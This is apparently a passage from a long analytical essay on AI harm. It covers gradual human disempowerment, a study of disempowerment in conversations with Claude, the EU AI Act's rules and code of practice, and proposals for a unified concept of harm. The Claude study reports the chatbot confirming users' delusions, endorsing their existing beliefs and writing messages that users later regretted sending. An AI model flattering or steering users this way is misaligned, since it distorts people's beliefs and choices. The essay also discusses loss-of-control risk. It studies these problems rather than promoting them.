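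States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and this can protect citizens from a government that cares only about its budget. Suppose such a government collects 80 units a year in taxes on wages and 20 in taxes on AI companies. If it abolished elections, it could cut public services and save 10 units, but workers would strike or emigrate, and wage taxes would fall by a quarter, or 20 units. It would lose 10 units overall, so it keeps the elections. Later, wages bring in only 20 units and AI companies 80. The same unrest now costs 5 units, so abolishing elections would leave the government 5 units better off. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Police and soldiers provide another check because they can refuse orders, and a government that replaced them with machines would remove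 it.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideologies can do terrible harm, but one that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. If AI systems could create and spread an ideology among themselves, it could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another only moves the problem. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Competition also makes disempowerment hard to stop, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that goes without AI may fall behind its enemies.

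They describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would hold it back, so they portray people as onlookers. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has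 strong protections for workers and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy.

His examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, as he acknowledges. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and the argument is about what happens when employers no longer need them. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. If he is right, people might organize while they can still withhold something valuable. But he also expects those whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI to organize on the other side.

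The Chinese example also shows why the kinds of disempowerment are worth separating. A ruling party might well keep AI systems under human control, but that would do little for citizens who have no control over the party.

A different objection is that people don't need jobs to have power if they own shares in AI companies or if governments tax those companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, accepts their argument and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax can pay for pensions and schools, but it also makes the government rely on AI for revenue, which is what weakened citizens' position in the first place.

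*Position* also overstates the evidence from oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say, so these countries are better examples of people living comfortably without power than of people living in poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people's work, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run its oil industry, army and courts.

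States also support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This is a problem for the argument because it suggests that votes and sympathy, not just usefulness, protect people. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that most pensioners used to work, that nearly all have relatives who do, and that human officials pay the pensions. No society has existed in which hardly anyone was useful to the economy or the state, so neither side can test its view directly. The argument shows that obedient AI systems would not by themselves keep people in control, but it doesn't show how likely people are to lose control.

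### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Disempowerment of individuals is easier to study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1,499,397 conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, a woman has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't what she believes. Or she might understand the facts and know what she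 values, but submit a comment the chatbot wrote that argues against what she values.

Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for a conversation to lead to such a distortion. It looked separately for signs that a distortion had actually happened.

| | A conversation with severe potential | Sign of actual distortion | Share with actual distortion |
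|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | The user acts on the false belief | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user regrets adopting its judgement | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | The user sends a message Claude wrote and regrets it | 0.018% |

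About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported the one-in-1,300 figure as "signs of reality distortion", which makes it sound as if that many users had been misled.

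The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude more often endorsed what users already believed than invented falsehoods. Some users asked it for the exact words to send a romantic interest, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me" about the messages they had sent.

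In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of approving ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values. Training a chatbot simply to earn approval might therefore make it more disempowering, but the users rated whole conversations and never saw a less disempowering answer to compare. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to predict which replies people will prefer. On 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, choosing the replies this model scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

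### How far to trust the rates

Two other Claude models filtered and rated the conversations. A small one discarded those that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To check these ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, though the 96% figure counts a severe rating of a moderate case as agreement.

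A check on 50 conversations is too small to establish rates this low. About 1,140 conversations were rated as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly given that rating to just one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false positives. Some errors are visible in the results. For example, a category meant for users who submit to the chatbot's authority also included users who made the chatbot call *them* "Master".

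The study probably also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it so. They also say the study doesn't provide precise estimates. It is good evidence that these patterns exist and cluster in personal conversations, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

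In the rated sample, conversations with disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

### Is losing power a harm in itself?

A woman might let a chatbot run her life, including what she eats, whom she dates and how she votes. Suppose its decisions are accurate and in line with her values, and she is delighted. Under the definition that Sharma and colleagues use, she isn't disempowered, because they judge by how things turn out for her and not by what she could still do alone. On the counterfactual account of harm, the arrangement doesn't harm her, because she is better off than she would be without it.

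Someone who thinks power matters only for its consequences can still worry that the company might change the chatbot, or that she might lose the ability to notice its mistakes. She might also lose her sense of purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* discusses this danger for a whole society whose people are safe and comfortable but have nothing worthwhile left to do. These risks are reasons to think she may be harmed later, but they don't show that she has been harmed already.

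Republican political philosophers (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) think something is already wrong. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them today, holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him and lets him do what he likes, but the slave acts by permission and has reason to keep the master in a good mood. On this view, the slave is unfree even if he is content and his master will never change.

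This explains why critical scholars in AI ethics object to a company's power over people who have no complaints about its product. If the company can change the delighted woman's chatbot whenever it likes and she cannot contest the change, the company dominates her. Young likewise lists domination separately from deprivation in her definition of structural injustice. Sharma and colleagues come close to this idea when they compare the potential for disempowerment to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's medicines and much of what she understands about her illness, so the potential exists even if he is scrupulous. But they treat this potential as a warning sign, while a republican would ask whether the patient can get a second opinion or hold the doctor to account.

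Whether domination counts as a harm depends on the account of harm. It is a harm on Feinberg's account if people have an interest in not living at someone else's mercy. Otherwise it is better to call it a wrong. Critics object that the idea of domination covers too much. A large enough group of neighbors could always gang up on someone, but it seems odd to say that they dominate her just by living there. Republican theorists can answer that laws and courts make such power much less arbitrary, but nobody can remove it entirely.

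The republican idea of domination applies less easily to humanity's loss of control. A master is an agent with a will of his own, and so is a company, more or less. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody has to be in charge. Thousands of companies and governments could each hand a little more control to AI for competitive reasons, leaving people powerless without a master. A republican has to say either that a whole economy can dominate people or that this loss is bad for some other reason.

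### When the loss is permanent

AI safety researchers mostly argue that human disempowerment would be bad because of its effects on the future. Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential catastrophe even in a milder version where living standards need not fall, because people could no longer direct the world's resources toward anything they value. For example, almost the whole economy might go into computing projects that mean nothing to any human.

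On this reasoning, power is very valuable, but only as a means. Suppose an AI system offers to govern the world, and people can never dismiss it once they accept. The future is worth 100 units if people keep governing themselves and 120 if the system governs well, but there is a 30% chance that the system will govern so badly that the future is worth nothing. Accepting is then worth 0.7 × 120 = 84, so people should refuse. If they could dismiss a bad system in time and go back to governing themselves, accepting would be worth 84 + 0.3 × 100 = 114, and they should agree.

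So the safety argument depends mostly on permanence. But if the system were certain to govern well, accepting it would have the higher expected value, 120 against 100, even if people had no way to dismiss it. Humanity's permanent loss of power would then not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, which depends on lost expected value. A republican would still refuse, because people would live permanently under a master, even if a kind one.

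The two views also differ over shorter periods. Bostrom classes a ten-year tyranny as endurable because humanity could recover from it. For someone who regards domination as a wrong, those ten years are themselves the harm, and the victims may not live to see the recovery.

### Whose power is it?

When Kulveit and colleagues write that present institutions broadly satisfy "human preferences", they set aside whether those institutions are just. That is reasonable for explaining how things could get worse, but it hides large differences in how much power people have to lose. To illustrate the relative disempowerment humanity could face, they describe Indigenous peoples in North America, who are already in that position. These peoples' art and traditions are flourishing in some ways, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

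Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for measuring disempowerment have the same difficulty. One is to track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Suppose ten companies, each run by a board that includes elected workers, merge into one whose owner makes every major decision. Thousands of workers have lost their say, but the measure stays at zero because humans still make all the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how wealth is distributed, which would catch some of this, but a worker can lose her vote on a board without losing any money.

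Their argument nevertheless matters a lot to people with little power. A garment worker in a dictatorship can't vote out her government and owns no shares. Her labor may be all she has to bargain with, because her employer has to treat her tolerably only while he needs someone to sew the shirts. She would lose that bargaining power to automation long before a shareholder lost control of his company. Yet a policy that only preserved human influence as it is now distributed would leave her almost as powerless as she is today.

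## How does the EU AI Act combine rights and systemic risk?

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, draws on both conceptions of harm. It covers a biased hiring tool as well as a model that could help somebody make a nerve agent, whereas California's SB 53 counts only large disasters. Article 3(2), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, as safety engineers do. But Article 1, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, lists health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection", as things the law protects.

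The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. An employer can violate them without leaving anyone worse off, so "harm" in the Act includes much of what philosophers would call a wrong. The definition of risk doesn't specify how to measure the severity of such a wrong, or how to combine severity with probability.

The Act keeps the two conceptions mostly apart. One set of rules covers particular uses of AI and largely concerns rights. Another covers the most advanced general-purpose models and largely concerns large-scale dangers.

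### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 5 bans some uses outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on crime prediction applies no matter how accurate the software is or how evenly its errors fall on different groups, so it addresses the objection to "precrime" that disparity metrics don't capture. A tool that helps officials assess documented criminal conduct can avoid the ban, but counts as high-risk instead.

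The Act bans manipulation only when a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Rosa, whose companion chatbot pleaded with her to stay up, enjoyed her ten extra minutes, so the ban probably wouldn't protect her even if the app wronged her. It might protect the users whose health suffered.

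The Act allows high-risk uses but regulates them. Annex III lists these uses, which include software for hiring, education, credit, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. AI ethics researchers have studied these settings most, and nearly all the harm in them would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Providers have to manage the risks (Article 9) and check their data for bias (Article 10). Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt its system from the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

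Article 27 requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed, and what the organization will do if they are. This applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If the ten employers that share a screening model are ordinary companies, none of them has to make this assessment, even though the model is high-risk. A public hospital that used the same model would have to make one.

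### Rules for the most advanced models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules because other companies build them into many products. The strictest of these rules apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

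To decide which models are covered, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The operation count is a rough sign of capability, which is only a hazard, and it does not measure the probability or severity of harm.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has many users. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) mentions R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek says R1's training stayed under the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it.

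Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California, by comparison, requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

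### How discrimination became optional

Article 55 gives little detail on which risks to assess, so a code of practice fills in the details. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts wrote it between 2024 and 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

According to Mondaq, the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of six types of systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, still objected that the draft favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights violations already supported by evidence. This objection is incomplete under the Act's definition of risk,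 because an unlikely harm can still be a large risk if it is severe enough. CDT agreed that the Code should consider both likelihood and severity.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that discrimination stayed on the compulsory list until the third draft, in March 2025. That draft required companies to assess only four risks and moved discrimination to an optional list, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent and threats to democratic processes. The optional list also included major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, so it was not confined to the concerns of AI ethics.

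The drafters and their defenders gave several reasons:

- Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker software can discriminate too.
- Other parts of the Act, and other laws such as the GDPR, would deal with the remaining risks better.
- Rights violations arise more clearly in finished products than in the models underneath.
- The Code would be easier to follow if it built on safety frameworks that many companies already had.

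The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Code. Fortune (2025) reports that they found it "dangerous, undemocratic" to present mandatory duties as voluntary, and feared that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups sent their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). In response to the point about existing frameworks, it argues that all but one failed to deal meaningfully with human rights, so a code built on them would have the same gap. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) also objects to what the draft kept, describing two of its systemic risk categories as among the most problematic.

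CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes the claim that other laws would cover the remaining risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to rights, but only on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the AI Act, few private companies have to carry out Article 27 assessments, and Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by giving users technical information.

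Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on a large model that rates applicants lower for writing in a certain dialect. The start-up can't retrain the model, and under the third draft the model's developer might never have looked for the problem. CDT's conclusion that Article 9 wouldn't cover such a risk seems too strong, because the start-up could test for the bias, correct the ratings or choose another model. But it would have to discover the bias by itself, as would every other company that used the model.

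The drafters had a good case based on the Act's wording. Article 3(65) includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can affect, but it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Critics point out that a model can qualify for the rules because of its reach, but this determines which models the rules cover, not which of their risks count as systemic.

CDT's better reply accepts the drafters' test and cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If so, this form of discrimination can increase with capability. Recital 110 of the Act, which explains systemic risks, also mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

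The drafters also applied their test unevenly. They kept manipulation among the risks that providers must assess, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a small model to persuade, which suggests that this danger isn't clearly specific to the most advanced models.

### What the final Code requires

The final Code, from July 2025, is a partial compromise. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every company that signs must assess four specified risks:

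- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

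The risks from the optional list, including those to privacy and the environment and the risk of discrimination, now have an intermediate status. Companies must draw on them when listing the risks their model could pose. They then keep the ones that meet the conditions in Article 3(65), one of which is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

For example, a company might find that its new model gives worse career advice to people with foreign names. It then has to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk. But if older models gave equally bad advice, the company can conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and take it no further under the Code, even if the new model has a hundred times as many users. A company whose model might help someone make a nerve agent can't dismiss the risk this way, because the four specified risks are exempt from this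 test.

The company has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk that it keeps, though labels such as "unlikely" and "high" are enough. It then has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and it may not release the model if the risk exceeds that level. CDT had called this kind of safeguard crucial for fundamental rights.

Manipulation comes closest to uniting the two conceptions of harm. The Code's description of it mentions damage to democracy and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics such as race. But the description covers only influence on large populations or powerful individuals, so it would exclude Rosa's app unless somebody used the app to sway an election.

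In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed 10²⁵ operations, and ask the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. That would spare smaller developers a lot of work, but it would confirm the reading that the rules for models don't cover most discrimination.

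### Can a right have a severity score?

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines whether the definition of risk in Article 3(2) can be applied to fundamental rights. Some legal scholars think it contradictory to put a number on a fundamental right. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that effects on rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Yet courts sometimes put a price on a violation. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to another country.

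The award doesn't show that privacy is worth €400. Losing control over one's data may harm people by making them fear what someone will do with it, and that fear is hard to observe. Courts also have no price for democracy or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking violations by how seriously they interfere with a right, without giving each one a price. Courts already make such comparisons when rights conflict, for example when they decide that one person's privacy outweighs a company's freedom to do business.

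A severity ranking is useful, but it cannot simply be multiplied by a probability. Suppose system A has a 60% chance of causing a moderate violation and system B has a 30% chance of causing a severe one. The table shows these chances multiplied by two different sets of severity scores.

| Scores for minor, moderate and severe | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
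| 1, 10 and 100 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

Both sets of scores rank the violations in the same order, but A is riskier under the first and B under the second. Gasiola and colleagues think that many rulings taken together could reveal both the order of the violations and how much weight courts give each factor. This might work if judges were consistent, but new kinds of violation would still have no score.

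On their reading, the Act mostly avoids this multiplication by considering severity first. Article 5 bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely it is to hurt anyone. Annex III lists uses that could cause serious harm, and a provider can only then argue under Article 6(3) that the risk in its own case is insignificant. The Act also weighs a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it, which is why emotion recognition at work can be legal for medical reasons.

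A severity-first approach should appeal to people in both fields, because a low probability excuses neither a grave violation of rights nor a possible catastrophe. But the approach can overlook small, very frequent harms, because someone may dismiss them as minor before counting them. For example, thousands of upsetting social media posts may affect a person's mental health even though each one does little damage.

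### Rare per conversation, common per year

The probability in Article 3(2) is also ambiguous. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the same system can seem safe or dangerous depending on which event the probability refers to.

Suppose a welfare office's chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A million claimants each use it ten times a year, which makes ten million conversations. If harm is equally likely in each conversation and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n conversations is:

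**P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ**

| Event | Conversations (n) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A particular conversation does harm | 1 | 0.001% |
| A particular claimant suffers harm within a year | 10 | 0.01% |
| Somebody suffers harm on a particular day | about 27,400 | about 24% |
| Somebody suffers harm within a year | 10,000,000 | almost 100% |

All four figures describe the same chatbot, which harms about 100 people a year (0.00001 × 10,000,000). A company that wanted to avoid regulation would quote the first figure, and a campaigner against the chatbot would quote the last. The last figure is not very informative either, because it would also be almost 100% if the chatbot harmed 10,000 people a year. The expected number of harms is a better guide than any of these probabilities, since it doesn't depend on how one divides up the year.

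Even the expected number of victims doesn't show who is harmed. If all 100 victims came from a group of 10,000 claimants who speak a minority language, each member would have a 1% chance of harm within a year, a hundred times the average for all claimants. An assessment that satisfied both fields would have to report the total number of victims and the rate of harm in each group.

### Risk hacking

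Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk makes a system look less dangerous. The Act gives providers an incentive to do this because they assess their own systems and can avoid the duties for high-risk systems if they find no significant risk under Article 6(3).

A supplier can make a risk look smaller by quoting the probability per conversation, or by collecting little data. If the welfare office's supplier checked only 1,000 conversations, it would have a 99% chance of finding no harm. It could then report a harm rate of zero, and so a risk of zero whatever the severity. But finding no harm in 1,000 conversations is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean about 30,000 harms over ten million conversations.

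Regulators could require companies to report the upper limit instead of the observed rate. Companies would then have a reason to check more conversations, because each clean one would lower the figure. But a small company with a safe product might look dangerous only because it couldn't afford much testing. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, since no single one suits every case. They infer their concern from the Act's incentives and don't document any company that has done this.

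### What applies now

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives August 2, 2026 as the original date for the rules on Annex III systems. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates, which the table lists with the others as of October 2026.

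| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | From December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts | From August 2, 2028 |

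The oldest rules are the bans, most of which protect rights, so the timetable doesn't simply favor AI safety over AI ethics. The newest bans also cover two harms that developers did not have to assess under the Code's third draft. Legislators could ban these uses without showing that the harms were specific to the most advanced models.

The delay to the high-risk rules leaves a gap between the Act's bans and its rules for advanced models. The Commission can now fine a company that releases an advanced model without assessing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. But an employer whose screening software rejects women with gaps in their careers has no duties under the high-risk rules until December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The Article 27 assessments are also delayed, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Equality and data-protection law still apply to the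 employer, but an applicant usually has to suspect discrimination before she can challenge it. The Act's testing and record-keeping would have made that discrimination easier to find.

The delay also weakens one argument for the Code's treatment of discrimination. Its drafters relied partly on other parts of the Act to protect fundamental rights, but the most important ones don't apply yet. Until they do, a developer may decide that bias in its model isn't a systemic risk, and a company that builds a hiring tool on the model has no duty under the Act to look for that bias either.

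## Can one concept of harm serve both fields?

The EU AI Act accommodates both conceptions of harm by giving each its own set of rules. Some researchers have more ambitiously proposed a single concept that would cover both a biased hiring tool and a runaway system. It is fairly easy to put both under one name, but harder to make the concept help someone choose which harms to reduce when they can't reduce them all at once.

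### Preventing any harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as the prevention of any harm from AI's development and deployment. They are proposing what the term ought to mean, given what people need it for, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. They don't claim that researchers already use the term that way. They want a concept that explains why AI safety's central research projects belong together and that helps to reduce harm.

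They have a good case on the first point. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Much of the technical work that everyone calls AI safety consists of experiments on existing models and would apply to either problem. A definition that mentioned only future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of this work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue the second point by comparing three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI they can be expected to prevent. The second counts only catastrophes from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically exclude some useful projects. They also think the second would reward the wrong researchers. Two papers could describe much the same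 experiments on a current model, but only the one that linked its results to future systems would count as safety work.

This comparison comes close to assuming its conclusion. A community that always picked the projects that prevent the most harm could hardly do worse than one that followed the same rule with extra restrictions. Real funders would have to estimate how much harm each project prevents, and the two fields lack the common measure of harm needed to do that.

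Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice depends less on a common measure of harm. They want research on both kinds of harm to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. People who study deception by AI systems could then learn from those who study misinformation, even if the two groups disagree about the value of future lives.

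Under this definition, catastrophe would no longer automatically take priority in AI safety. AI ethics would lose part of its subject, including work on legitimate power and on explaining decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that safety research assumes that some outcome is harmful and that someone can tell when it occurs, so work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field too. Researchers could continue such work under the name of AI ethics, but they might struggle to get money if governments mostly funded "safety".

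### How far can "safety" stretch?

Fearnley and Habli describe a similar widening of "safety" without recommending it. They call it "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how words for harm gradually broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. People later applied the word to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder behavior, such as single acts.

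Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, in which a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. In AI, "safety" has since expanded to cover other kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and extinction. It has also expanded from injury and trauma to less severe harms such as anxiety and loneliness. If they are right, neither field can accuse the other of corrupting the original meaning, because injustice and extinction are both additions.

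That result depends on the starting point, however. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the concern with existential risk back to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay of a catastrophe in which machines would dominate people. Extinction looks much less like a recent addition if the history starts with that essay.

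A wider concept of harm has some advantages. Developers who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how one leads to another. They also have to be clearer about which harms they have dealt with. Engineers in industries such as transport and energy write "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If "safe" could mean safe from injury, bias or loss of control, the writer has to specify which harms the case covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

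Critics quoted by Fearnley and Habli think the word "safety" now covers too much. The journalist Reed Albergotti asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague concept also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing. But companies could exploit a narrow definition too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation of its current products.

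In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) suggest adding psychological harm, but not systemic harm, to the physical harms that safety engineers already assess. They include psychological harm because of the debate over social media, which led to new rules to protect users' minds. They leave out systemic harm because current safety methods can't handle it in practice. Under their proposal, a companion app that made its users depressed would count as unsafe. The screening model that shut 300 people out of every large employer in a city probably wouldn't, because that harm came from ten separate purchases of a product that was no less accurate than the human screeners it replaced.

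This may be a sensible division of labor, but a harm isn't smaller just because safety engineers lack a method for it. The same reasoning would make it hard to treat extinction as a safety problem, since no one can check an estimate of that risk against past cases.

### What a common list leaves open

Listing risks avoids the need to define harm. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database released in 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains. One domain covers discrimination and toxic content, and another includes AI systems that fail or pursue their own goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers fewer risks, grouped into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

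A company can use a list of risks to check what it has forgotten to test. But the entries are different kinds of things. A biased dataset is a hazard, a wrongful arrest is a harm, and a secret decision that nobody can appeal may be a wrong that leaves no one worse off. The number of entries in a domain reflects how often earlier writers mentioned and subdivided such risks, so it doesn't show how bad they are. A regulator with enough staff for one investigation would learn from the list that biased hiring and help with weapons are both risks of AI, but not which to investigate.

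### Giving one group's losses more weight

To choose, she would need a rule for trading one harm against another. One option, as with the health chatbot, is to give a disadvantaged group's losses extra weight. In the earlier hiring example, system 1 wrongly rejects 800 qualified people from group A and 200 from group B, while system 2 rejects 560 and 300. If a rejection in group A counts as 1 and a rejection in group B counts as w, system 2 does less harm when:

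**560 + 300w < 800 + 200w**

This simplifies to 100w < 240, or w < 2.4. System 2 rejects 240 fewer people in group A but 100 more in group B, so it is the better choice only if each additional rejection in group B counts less than 2.4 times as much as a rejection in group A.

One possible basis for w is that the same loss hurts some people more than others. Economists often assume that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of her income, so the harm from losing a small sum is inversely proportional to her income. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs every applicant the same small sum, and people in group A typically earn $60,000. If people in group B typically earn $30,000, w is 60,000 ÷ 30,000 = 2, which favors system 2. If they earn $20,000, w is 3, which favors system 1.

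So far this is ordinary utilitarian arithmetic, with no special concern for justice. Prioritarians, who hold that helping people matters more the worse off they are, would increase the weight further. When group B earns $30,000, a prioritarian who multiplied the weight of 2 by anything above 1.2 would switch to system 1.

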